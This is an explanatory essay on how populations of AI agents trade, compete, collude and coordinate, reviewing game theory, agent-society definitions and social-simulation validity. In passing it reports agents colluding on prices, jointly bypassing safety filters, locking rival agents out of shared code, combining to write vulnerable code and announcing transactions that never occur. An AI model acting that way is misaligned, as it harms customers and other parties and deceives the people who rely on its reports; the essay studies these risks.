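# Economic behaviour and conflicts of interest in populations of interacting AI agents

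## What AI agents are, and the economic ideas the argument needs

AI agents are programs that use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Companies and individuals use them for tasks that involve other parties, such as buying, booking, negotiating and editing shared code. Some of those other parties are now agents too. When many agents interact, they trade and compete for scarce resources, and the overall result can be one that no person asked any of them to produce. Research on such populations draws on both computer science and economics.

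### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and lets it act between rounds of generating text. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 policy post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with an expense claim. A user asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model plans the steps (read each photo, find the amount and the vendor, choose a category, submit) and starts on them. Suppose the employer's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. That response goes back to the model as new text. The model has no information about the limit, so it asks the user whether it may look up the expense policy on the shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, revises the plan and continues until it has submitted the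 claim or needs the user again.

The agent acts on the outside world only through tools, which are the services its software lets it use, such as email, a calendar, the expense system and a web browser. Without them the model could read the receipt but not file it. The remaining part is memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, so an agent that works for hours has to write notes to a file and read them back later. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes a Claude agent that played a Pokémon game this way over thousands of steps, keeping maps and running tallies that it consulted after each context reset. Memory matters for economic behaviour because an agent with no record of past dealings cannot reward a partner who dealt fairly or avoid one who cheated.

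Definitions of "agent" used to vary widely, but by September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison thought that engineers had more or less settled on "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition excludes what Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) calls workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps and the points where the program calls a model. Because the model chooses the steps in an agent, nobody can predict how a population of agents will behave from their code alone.

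### Principals, teams and populations

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that the principal is ultimately responsible for the agent's actions. An agent can serve its principal badly by misreading an instruction or following it too literally.

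Many systems with several agents are teams. A lead agent splits a job into parts, passes each part to a subagent and combines the answers. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, a subagent may read tens of thousands of words and return a summary of a page or two. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. The three agents do different work, but none has a purpose apart from the code they produce together.

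In the populations that concern economists, each agent has what Lee and colleagues call an individualised objective, a goal it can pursue even against other agents or the system as a whole. Different agents can have the same goal. Every trader in a market may try to maximise its own profit, and the traders get in each other's way because they all want the same thing. The agents must also affect one another. A commercial chatbot holds conversations with enormous numbers of people, but one conversation doesn't affect the next, so together they are not a population in this sense. Large populations that keep interacting under shared rules may count as an "agent society", for which Lee and colleagues propose four defining properties.

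Agents with the same principal usually share a goal, but agents with different principals sometimes do too, so the number of principals does not determine whether a group is a team. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two self-driving cars on the same road. A crash would harm both cars far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit either, so for most purposes their interests coincide.

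Agents perform differently in a team than in a population. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a defined request and a defined answer. They struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Most businesses have not yet deliberately put agents in that position. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they found that companies rarely connected different agents by design. The agents still interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases, and customers had begun sending their own agents to services built for human visitors.

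### A dilemma in four cells

Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example of how individual objectives can conflict. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose two such assistants, A and B, operate in a town with few tables, and each either holds one table or grabs as many as it can. The invented numbers below show the value of the evening to each assistant's user, with A's user first.

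| | B holds one table | B grabs many |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds one table** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs many** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents hold one table each, both users dine well. If only one agent grabs many tables, its user gets the best choice of restaurants and the other user gets no table. If both grab many tables, each user has a poor choice, and the restaurants start asking for deposits.

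If B holds one table, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 0 by holding one table and 1 by grabbing. A therefore does better by grabbing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice and also grabs, so each user ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 if each agent had held one table.

This is a social dilemma because each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all are selfish than if all show restraint. Game theorists call the restrained choice cooperating, the selfish choice defecting, and this two-party version the prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same: defecting alone is worth most (5), followed by mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1) and cooperating alone (0).

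The lower right cell is also an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. An assistant that stopped grabbing while the other continued would drop from 1 to 0. The upper left cell is not an equilibrium, because either assistant could go from 3 to 5 by grabbing. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the agents.

Mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium when the game is repeated. Let *p* be the chance that another evening follows the present one, and suppose each assistant holds back until the other grabs once, then grabs for ever after. Steady restraint is worth 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *p*). Grabbing now brings 5 once and 1 on every later evening, which is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Restraint is worth at least as much whenever *p* is one half or more, so cooperation can then be an equilibrium, though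 mutual defection remains one too. Cooperation fails if the agents calculate strictly and know which round is last. Nothing can punish a defection in that round, so both defect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

All of this assumes that A chooses independently of B, which is doubtful when both run on the same model. In a single-model population, every agent runs on the same model, even if each serves a different principal. A mixed population runs on several models. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents on one model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different companies' models.

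Some decision theorists think that this kind of similarity can justify cooperating in the dilemma. If A can be confident that B will make the same choice, then both will get 3 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects, so A should cooperate. Hammond and colleagues review this reasoning as a possible route to cooperation between similar AI systems. The little evidence in Anthropic's study is discouraging. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which lowered their total reward. Anthropic gives no figures for that game, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

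### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Social dilemmas are one of several sources of trouble in groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives agree. They were writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI.

Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, one trained further on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The first had learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the second to the left. Both aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The researchers picked conventions they knew would clash,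 so the experiment shows that competent agents can block each other but gives little evidence of how often they will.

They also expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, since agents with a common goal have no reason to withhold information. The evidence is mixed. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, built a game in which an agent lost nothing by helping another and all agents were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Both models have since been superseded, and Anthropic has tested later ones by having groups of up to 80 agents write a fantasy game in 12 hours, where an agent's proposed change counts only once it is merged into the common code. At 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few of them.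 Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and got its changes merged.

Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. The 1, 1 cell qualifies, since 3, 3 is better for both. A conflict of interest, by contrast, is a situation in which an agent can meet its objective only by harming another agent or its own principal, or by breaking a shared rule. The two booking assistants have a conflict of interest every evening, even when both hold back and all goes well.

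Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason not to want. If A and B in the table are rival shops, "hold one table" becomes "keep the price high" and "grab many" becomes "undercut". The payoffs can stay the same, but customers now pay higher prices in the 3, 3 cell, so the public is better off when the shops defect. Collusion is explicit when the parties send each other messages and tacit when each only watches and matches the other. Pricing agents can collude tacitly.

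### Measuring who ends up with what

That definition of conflict does not account for inequality. The cell in which A takes 5 and B gets 0 does not count as a failure, because B cannot gain unless A loses. A population in which one agent owns everything may likewise waste nothing. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of inequality, usually the Gini coefficient.

To compute it, take every ordered pair of agents (counting each agent's pairing with itself), find the difference between their holdings, average those differences, and divide by twice the mean holding. In symbols, for *n* agents with holdings *x* and mean *m*:

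G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2*n*²*m*)

Suppose six agents share 60 credits, so the mean is 10. If each holds 10, every difference is zero, so the coefficient is zero. If one agent holds all 60, then 10 of the 36 ordered pairs match that agent with one that has nothing, and the holdings in each of those pairs differ by 60. The differences sum to 600, the denominator is 2 × 36 × 10 = 720, and the coefficient is 600/720, or about 0.83.

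| Holdings of the six agents | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 40, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.50 |
| 60, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.83 |

The coefficient's maximum for *n* agents is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.83 for six agents and 0.99 for a hundred. A value of 0.8 therefore means near-total concentration among six agents but leaves some room for further concentration among a hundred. The two middle rows have the same score, although in one case half the agents have nothing and in the other one agent is far ahead of five equals. The coefficient also does not depend on the total being shared, so six agents with one credit each also score 0.

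### From Sugarscape to agent markets

Artificial populations are older than language models. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented Sugarscape, a grid on which sugar grows and simple programmed agents gather it. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) describes each agent as having a range of vision, a metabolic rate and a stock of sugar. An agent moves to the richest cell it can see, eats what is there, burns some of its stock and dies if the stock runs out. *Simulation of emergence in artificial societies* (2021) gives the study of wealth distribution as the model's purpose. According to *The Specification of Sugarscape* (2015), researchers also used it to study questions such as how inheritance changes that distribution. By 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues were studying agents that learned their behaviour, in social dilemmas that ran over many steps and let each agent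 react to what the others had done. Language models entered this work in 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues used them to run the agents in a small simulated town. In 2025 Jinghua Piao and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 such agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language models on a Sugarscape-style grid, where moving used two units of energy, standing still used one, and the agents could send each other messages in ordinary language. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 increasingly gave agents something to sell or a budget to spend, and agents also got public platforms of their own. The best known is Moltbook, a social network on which agents post, comment and vote, though Lee and colleagues caution that its public record does not show how much of the activity is the agents' own and how much their users prompted.

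## Are agent populations societies in their own right or models of human ones?

Many of the large agent populations built since 2023 are models of human society, called social simulations. Their agents stand in for people, so their results are useful only if they match what people do. Lee and colleagues argue that agent populations also deserve study for their own sake. Agents already deal with one another on behalf of companies and customers, and how they behave matters even if people would behave differently. Researchers have to decide which purpose a study serves before judging its evidence, because behaviour unlike that of people can invalidate a social simulation but still be a discovery about agents.

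### Four properties of an agent society

The case for a separate science starts from behaviours such as herding, price-fixing and the concentration of resources in a few hands, which no test of a single agent can reveal because they require a population. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers have to study the group, since agents that behave well alone may still behave badly together. They propose four properties for deciding which groups count as societies, and describe a system that fails each one.

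The first property is that each member has its own objectives. The coding team of planner, executor and reviewer lacks this property because only the team as a whole acts independently. A trading agent that maximises its own profit can serve, ignore or undermine the market operator's aims. Only agents with their own objectives can meaningfully compete, cooperate or come into conflict.

A platform's rules and governance determine which actions an agent is allowed to take, what information it sees, how disputes are settled and what happens after a violation. Agents operating on the open internet have no such framework. They may post, search and negotiate constantly, but they do so through improvised channels, with no common protocol and nobody to settle disputes.

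Autonomy means that the agent itself makes most of the decisions, even if its user sets the goal. Pre-programmed trading algorithms meet many of Lee and colleagues' criteria, since they trade in large numbers, under an exchange's rules, for the profit of the firms that own them. But they carry out strategies that people wrote in advance, so Lee and colleagues regard such a market as a society of firms rather than algorithms.

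The last property, scale and complexity, requires a large population whose members keep affecting one another, producing collective patterns that nobody could infer by studying each member alone. Two or three agents haggling over a price may have goals, rules and autonomy, but they are too few to form communities or start an opinion cascade.

Lee and colleagues expect four classes of behaviour in a population with these properties. Economic behaviour covers buying and selling, where an agent may respond to other agents' reviews and persuasion as well as to the product. Behaviour under conflict of interest arises when agents compete for something scarce, or when an agent's goal clashes with the platform's rules. For example, if the agents of well-resourced users took every appointment slot, the platform could cap the number each may hold. Unsafe and unethical behaviour includes deception,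 collusion and joint attempts to bypass a safety filter. System-level behaviour is the combined result of individual actions. In a prediction market, agents that each act competently may still follow the earliest bets and suppress minority views, and the operator could respond by temporarily hiding the running totals.

The classes overlap. Agents that fix prices are trading, harming outsiders and distorting a whole market at once, so the list is more useful for knowing what to look for than for sorting cases.

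### Which properties existing systems have

Lee and colleagues also check existing systems against their definition. Two simulate everyday human life. Park and colleagues built a small town, and *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a city of 10,000 agents. Two others examine how order arises without central direction. Ashery and colleagues let agents settle on shared names for things, and Takata and colleagues watched identical agents gradually take on different roles. The list also includes small simulated markets with competing sellers, which several groups have set up. The last is Moltbook, the social network for agents. A dash in the table means that Lee and colleagues state no verdict.

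| System | Individualised objectives | Rules and governance | Autonomy | Scale and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' town | No, the agents share cooperative goals | – | Yes | No |
| AgentSociety | Largely no | Largely no, the designers fixed the rules | – | Yes |
| Ashery and colleagues' naming experiments | Underdeveloped | – | Yes | Underdeveloped |
| Takata and colleagues' identical agents | Only a weak form | No | – | No |
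| Small simulated markets | Yes | Yes in one study, which added enforcement | Partly | No |
| Moltbook | Little evidence | – | Little evidence | Yes |

No system has all four. The large populations lack clear objectives of their own, and the markets in which agents compete are small, often with only two sellers. Lee and colleagues therefore accept that no valid agent society exists yet.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

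Social simulation has a longer record and a more obvious use. Representative samples of people are expensive and hard to recruit, and no government can introduce the same policy twice to compare the results. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could supply data that researchers treat as if it came from human subjects. It recommends starting with pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm.

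Researchers who use AI agents as models of people can point to good results. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 predict the outcomes of 70 survey experiments on representative American samples. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual results, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. Two versions of the older GPT-3 did much worse, at 0.25 and −0.09. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for an hour or two each and gave a model the transcripts. The resulting agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

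Anthis and colleagues note that Hewitt and colleagues, who ran the first of these tests, did not report how GPT-4 did on the outcomes that people found hard to predict, which are the ones a scientist would learn most from. Both tests also concern people who answer on their own. An agent that predicts one person's answers may still go wrong over many rounds of interaction with other agents, because the agents respond to one another's small errors.

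AgentSociety is an attempt to build a whole interacting population. Each agent has a profile, emotions, needs, a job, money and friends, and plans its day according to its needs. The 10,000 agents had about five million interactions, most of them not social. An average agent had 492 interactions a day, of which 466 were requests for information about the city around it and nine were messages to other agents. The experiments whose size Piao and colleagues report were smaller, with between 200 and 1,000 agents.

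Two of those experiments can be compared with real events. One simulated Hurricane Dorian, which reached the south-eastern United States in 2019. Its 1,000 agents, modelled on residents of Columbia, South Carolina, received weather updates as the storm approached. The share of agents who travelled fell from between 70% and 90% to about 30% and then recovered. Location data from the city showed a similar fall and recovery. In the other experiment, Piao and colleagues ran a simulated economy twice with a population modelled on Texas, once unchanged and once with an unconditional payment of $1,000 a month to every agent. The payment raised consumption and lowered scores on a depression questionnaire, as a real trial in Texas had done.

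This support is weaker than it looks, because matching the direction of the change is an easy test. Any model trained on text about hurricanes can predict that people will stay at home during one. The size and speed of the response are harder to predict, and the simulated curve differed from the real one at the storm's peak. For the basic income, Piao and colleagues compare only the direction of the effects.

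Population size is no longer the obstacle to simulating societies with AI agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes a social media simulator called OASIS that supports up to a million agents, and according to *ABSClaw* (2026), a system called Light Society has passed a billion. To reduce computation, OASIS does not call the language model for every action, and Light Society replaces it for many agents with smaller models trained to imitate it. Running a full model for every agent still takes a lot of computation. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), 19,235 agents needed about 275,000 model calls to complete 15 steps, even though the software handled similar agents in batches.

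### Why convincing agents do not make a valid simulation

Li and Tao (2026), who want simulation to succeed, argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that the field has made two mistakes. First, it has mistaken convincing role-play for faithful simulation, when an agent can talk like a voter and still decide by a process that no voter uses. Second, it has reduced society to conversation. Much of what people do depends on prices, laws, moderation and how the content they see is ranked, and the same people can behave very differently when those change.

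Li and Tao make the second point precise by writing out what a simulator must do at each step:

1. Determine what each agent sees.
2. Select the agents that may act.
3. Let each selected agent choose an action, given what it sees and what it believes and remembers.
4. Update every agent's beliefs and memory.
5. Update the environment and the network of connections.

The language model makes the choice in step 3. The researcher has to specify the rest, and often does so without noticing. To study a new policy, for example, a researcher may describe it in every agent's prompt. All the agents then know about the policy from the start, while real people would hear of it at different times or never. If the simulated public reacts quickly, the prompt may be the reason.

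Others believe that better agents would fix most of these problems, and Li and Tao take Anthis and colleagues to be among them. Li and Tao answer that an accurate copy of a person, placed in a badly specified world, will still produce the wrong society. A second worry is that a fully specified world would bring back the rigid rule-based models that language models were supposed to replace. Li and Tao grant the tension but point out that leaving the rules unwritten just moves them into prompts and software defaults, where nobody can check them. I find no good reply to this among the defenders of simulation.

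Few published simulations would pass such a check. Of the 35 papers surveyed in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), 22 relied mainly on believability, meaning that a person or another model found the behaviour convincing. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which cites that count, adds that researchers often test whether an agent is believable and then treat the whole simulation as sound.

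Believable results can also be unstable. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the restaurant table above. Every agent was described as a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, and only the layout of that description varied between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. Across 30 runs per layout, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate changed by as much as 76 percentage points, while another model's changed by one point. A researcher who tried only one layout and one model could have reported almost any level of cooperation as a finding about people.

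A simulation may reproduce a population's overall behaviour without reproducing how individuals behave. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared agents with people who had played a repeated dilemma on a network. The agents reproduced the overall course of cooperation, but they varied less than people and followed different rules in responding to their neighbours. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports a similar result in another setting, where the main effects correlated with human data at 0.915 but the agents' responses varied between 20 and 300 times less than people's. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, warn that a simulation with so little variety may neglect marginal groups or reduce them to stereotypes. The averages may be good enough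 for a pilot study, but they are a poor basis for predicting anything that depends on a minority, such as a boycott or a bank run.

### What each programme counts as success

Researchers who study agent societies in their own right don't compare them with people, but they still need a way to tell a real result from a story. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) use the system's own records. They gave six initially identical agents ways to work, vote and transfer energy to one another, without telling them what social or economic strategy to follow. They counted an announced loan only when the records showed a matching transfer. This is a stricter test than reading the transcripts, because agents often talk about transactions that never happen.

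If bullet points can turn cooperators into defectors, a result from one prompt can be claimed only for that prompt, whether the researcher wants to learn about people or agents. In a simulation of people, the layout effect is pure error, because a person's disposition does not change with the formatting used to describe it. But among deployed agents, whose users write instructions in all sorts of ways, layout may be a real cause of behaviour and worth measuring.

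The programmes also differ in who bears the consequences. AgentSociety did not affect any Texan's finances, and its results matter only for what they reveal about Texans. In the worlds of Zhang and Shang, the agents themselves bear the consequences, because an agent whose energy reaches zero can no longer act. When agents act for principals, people bear consequences too, as when a shopping agent overpays with its user's money.

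In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) of Amazon Web Services doubt that losing energy in a game amounts to having something at stake. They argue that a language model learns by predicting text about other people's choices. It gains and loses nothing by those choices, and the text rarely shows what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently. They call language-model agents "predictors, not parties". They think such a model can reproduce the spread of opinions, conventions and new words, which depends on copying and adjusting. They don't think the same of cooperation, bargaining and punishment, because each exists only where somebody could do better by acting against the group.

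Downes and colleagues tested this with 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared store for eight periods. Some agents had only a description of the payoffs. Others had a reserve that started at 50 units, grew by whatever they drew and lost 20 units each period. If the reserve ran out, the agent left the game permanently. These agents had to draw more than 13.75 units a period on average to finish with anything left, since 50 + 8 × 13.75 = 8 × 20. Afterwards, every surviving agent stated how much it would draw for each amount the others might draw.

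When threatened with bankruptcy, the Llama and Nova agents shifted their stated plans towards what they needed to survive. The Claude agents did not change their plans, and 13 of the 60 with reserves went bankrupt because they drew too little. No agent on any model planned to take the maximum regardless of the others, whereas about 30% of people in a comparable human experiment were free riders.

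The absence of free riders is weaker evidence than it seems. The software granted every request in full and refilled the store even from zero, so one agent's greed could not hurt another and there was nothing to free-ride on. The human figure also comes from a different game. Downes and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the pilot cannot separate their explanation from Li and Tao's, which attributes the behaviour to the environment. The bankruptcies are harder to dismiss. Those agents ran out of reserves while sparing a store that was in no danger, as one would expect if they followed the story in the prompt and not the rules of the game.

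### When identical agents choose alike

The same result can count against using language models to simulate people and in favour of studying them as agents. In one simple game, two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20. Each player receives that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one below the other player's. When Gao and colleagues gave the game to language models in 2024, the models almost always chose 19 or 20, whereas people spread their choices widely, with a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues list this as a failure of diversity, and the models plainly simulate human players badly here.

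Now suppose the players are bidding agents that work for real customers. Two agents that both choose 19 receive 19 points each and no bonus. A rival who knows their habit chooses 18 and receives 38. The agents' uniformity is now a fact about the market, and it costs their customers money regardless of how people play the game.

The remedies also conflict. Anthis and colleagues suggest making agents more varied, for instance by giving each one an interview transcript from a different person. That would improve a simulation of people, but it would invalidate a study of what happens when thousands of customers use the same model with similar instructions. Conversely, similarity among agents in the laboratory is a finding about an agent population only if the agents deployed outside it are also similar to one another.

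Agents also differ from people in that software can copy them and erase their memories. The AgentSociety software lets an experimenter change an agent's mood or opinions in the middle of a run. It can also run the same city with and without a policy, which is a large part of the method's appeal. These abilities are convenient for simulating people, but copying and forgetting are part of the subject when studying agent societies. A user who can start ten copies of an agent may get ten votes, or replace a bad reputation with a clean one. Downes and colleagues argue that experiments which reset everything between episodes remove the pressure that produces social structure. A platform whose agents forget could have the same problem, however many agents it has.

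### Is the definition more than a stipulation?

Lee and colleagues chose their four properties with support from economics, sociology and social contract theory, rather than discovering them in agent populations, and they say that a valid society may need others. Under their definition, three agents are too few and 10,000 are enough, but the status of 30 or 300 is unclear. It is also unclear how much autonomy the agents need. Lee and colleagues exclude trading algorithms because their collective behaviour follows from human design, but people also train language models and write their prompts. Language model agents differ in that nobody wrote down their strategy in advance, but the extent to which a strategy is specified in advance is a matter of degree.

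Their verdicts do not always follow from the definition. They mark AgentSociety down because its designers fixed the rules, although the definition requires only constraints imposed by the system or platform. In one of Piao and colleagues' experiments, the simulated platform suspended accounts that kept sharing inflammatory messages, which is a penalty for breaking a rule. The verdict on objectives is also open to doubt, since each AgentSociety agent acts on its own needs for food, safety and social life. A more generous judge could rate AgentSociety much closer to a society than they do in their table.

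Downes and colleagues' argument poses a deeper problem for individualised objectives. If a model has nothing at stake, telling it to maximise profit may give it a role to play but no interest of its own. But Lee and colleagues ask only about behaviour, specifically whether an agent can pursue its goal against others. Downes and colleagues accept that a model that no longer learns can, in principle, pursue an objective, and they cite experiments in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, became free riders in a game that rewarded free riding. An agent that undercuts a competitor because it was prompted to still takes the sale. The objection is therefore more serious for simulations of human cooperation, where the reason for the behaviour matters, than for the study of what agents do in a market.

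A definition of a society that no existing system meets can still be useful if it helps researchers identify properties they can vary, such as how much agents are allowed to decide for themselves. It becomes a hindrance if its defenders use it to dismiss unwelcome results by saying the population was never a proper society. Researchers can guard against this by stating beforehand which property they expect to change which behaviour.

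A more modest position does not rely on the definition. Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, starts from the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of a social fact, a regularity such as language or law that no individual made and that shapes what individuals do. An "artificial social fact" is a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among agents, cannot be reduced to the behaviour of any one of them, and can then influence other agents. Bülbül claims only that such patterns exist and can be measured, and considers it unsound, for now, to say that AI systems have a society.

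The naming experiments of Ashery and colleagues support that claim. Their populations developed strong collective preferences that no single agent had shown at the start, and a large enough committed minority could overturn an established convention. This pattern appeared even though the agents had no conflicting objectives and the populations were too small to satisfy Lee and colleagues. But the pattern was a convention, and Downes and colleagues expect a disinterested predictor to reproduce conventions, among other things. Trade, debt and the control of scarce work are harder cases, because one agent's gain can be another's loss.

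## Three explanations of why agent populations behave as they do

Suppose the pricing agents of several rival shops keep prices high although no shop asked them to. Training may have given the language model behind the agents a habit of accommodating others. Perhaps the market makes matching a rival's price more profitable than undercutting it, and nobody penalises the matching. Or the shops' instructions may have suggested it, for instance by warning against price wars. The first explanation puts the responsibility on the company that trained the model, the second on the operator of the market, and the third on whoever wrote the prompts. All three have defenders as general accounts of how agent populations behave.

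### The model

Hammond and colleagues describe dispositions as character traits that are largely independent of an agent's goal but affect how it pursues that goal. Two agents told to maximise profit may differ in how readily they bluff, retaliate or compromise. Some of these traits come from training text written by people, who often assume wrongly that one side can gain only if the other loses. Competitive training may add others. If developers keep the agents that outscore their rivals, an agent benefits as much from lowering a rival's score as from raising its own.

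Anthropic reports that every model in its multi-agent study understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that agreement is not proof. However, the models were not disposed to act on this without prompting. They had learned about norms and reputation from text, but had not been through the long history that taught people to act on them. If this explanation is right, making models more knowledgeable will not help much.

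Anthropic treats prosociality, roughly a readiness to take others' aims into account, as a separate quality from capability. Its evidence is an experiment in which copies of one model received incompatible instructions for the same software. The more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and agreed to a truce afterwards. A capable agent can lock others out faster than a weak one. The experiment supports the claim that capability does not guarantee restraint. But it hardly shows that the two qualities are unrelated, because nearly all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce and the older models did worse.

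The remedy is to train agents to cooperate. Anthropic suspects that agents need to foresee how others will react, and to have the judgement to stop and ask a human when instructions clash. Hammond and colleagues suggest training environments that reward cooperation, starting with easy cases. They also suggest training with a wide variety of partners, since an agent that does well among similar agents may fail among hostile ones. Good training matters more for agents than for people because every copy of a model may share a bad disposition. Anderson warns of such correlated misbehaviour in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

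However, it is not obvious what developers should train agents to do. More sceptical agents would be harder to fool, but they would also be more likely to ignore a lone agent that has the decisive fact. Agents that have learned to cooperate with one another might find it easier to keep prices high, so they would also have to learn when their cooperation would harm outsiders.

### The rules

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) use "unruly swarms" to mean populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with the only catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time, and they expect AI agents to face the same choice in places without a harbourmaster, fines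 or reputations. They still regard training safe agents as essential, but want equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact.

In the general argument Hammond and colleagues give, an AI system is aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. Both restaurant assistants in the dilemma described earlier could be aligned in this sense and still leave both users worse off. Making the assistants more loyal to their users would not help, but limiting reservations would, even if the agents' character stayed the same.

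The same report lists seven risk factors that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion largely regardless of the agents' precise incentives. The examples below come from the report, and some are hypothetical.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that matters to a joint decision and another does not | A buyer who cannot trust the seller turns down a sound used car |
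| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections alter the whole group | After eight successive rewrites of news articles by GPT-3.5, the share of factual questions it answered correctly from them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour harmful traits | Agents rewarded for outscoring rivals may learn to harm them |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop that runs out of control | Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 flash crash, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
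| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or can make credible threats | Ransomware works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules and synthesising chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers can combine agents, or attack people through them | Two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, but single models did so in under 3% |

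Institutions could act on several of these. Unique identifiers for agents would allow reputations to form, which would give buyers a reason to believe an honest seller. Market operators can pause trading when prices fall too fast, as they did in 2010. Some items on the list, however, concern the agents themselves. Selection pressures work by changing dispositions, and the network effects include the possibility that many agents may share the flaws of a few models. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which models of similar ability cooperated at different rates in the same game, and they conclude that dispositions can matter too.

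In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) go further and treat safety as a property of how agents are connected. They contrast institutions with constitutions, sets of principles that some developers train a model to follow. A constitution can improve the conduct of a single agent, but its writers fix it in advance and cannot foresee everything that many agents will do together. An institution keeps interpreting, enforcing and revising its norms. In their design, the agents would propose new norms when behaviour drifts and reduce the influence of peers who break the existing ones. Some agents would make the rules, others would interpret them, and others would carry out the work.

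Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that supervisor agents may run on the same kind of model as the agents they watch, and so have the same biases. The theory is also hard to test as it stands, because it predicts that a population of aligned agents becomes unstable beyond an "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" but does not specify where that horizon lies. Bisconti and colleagues do propose measurements, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents.

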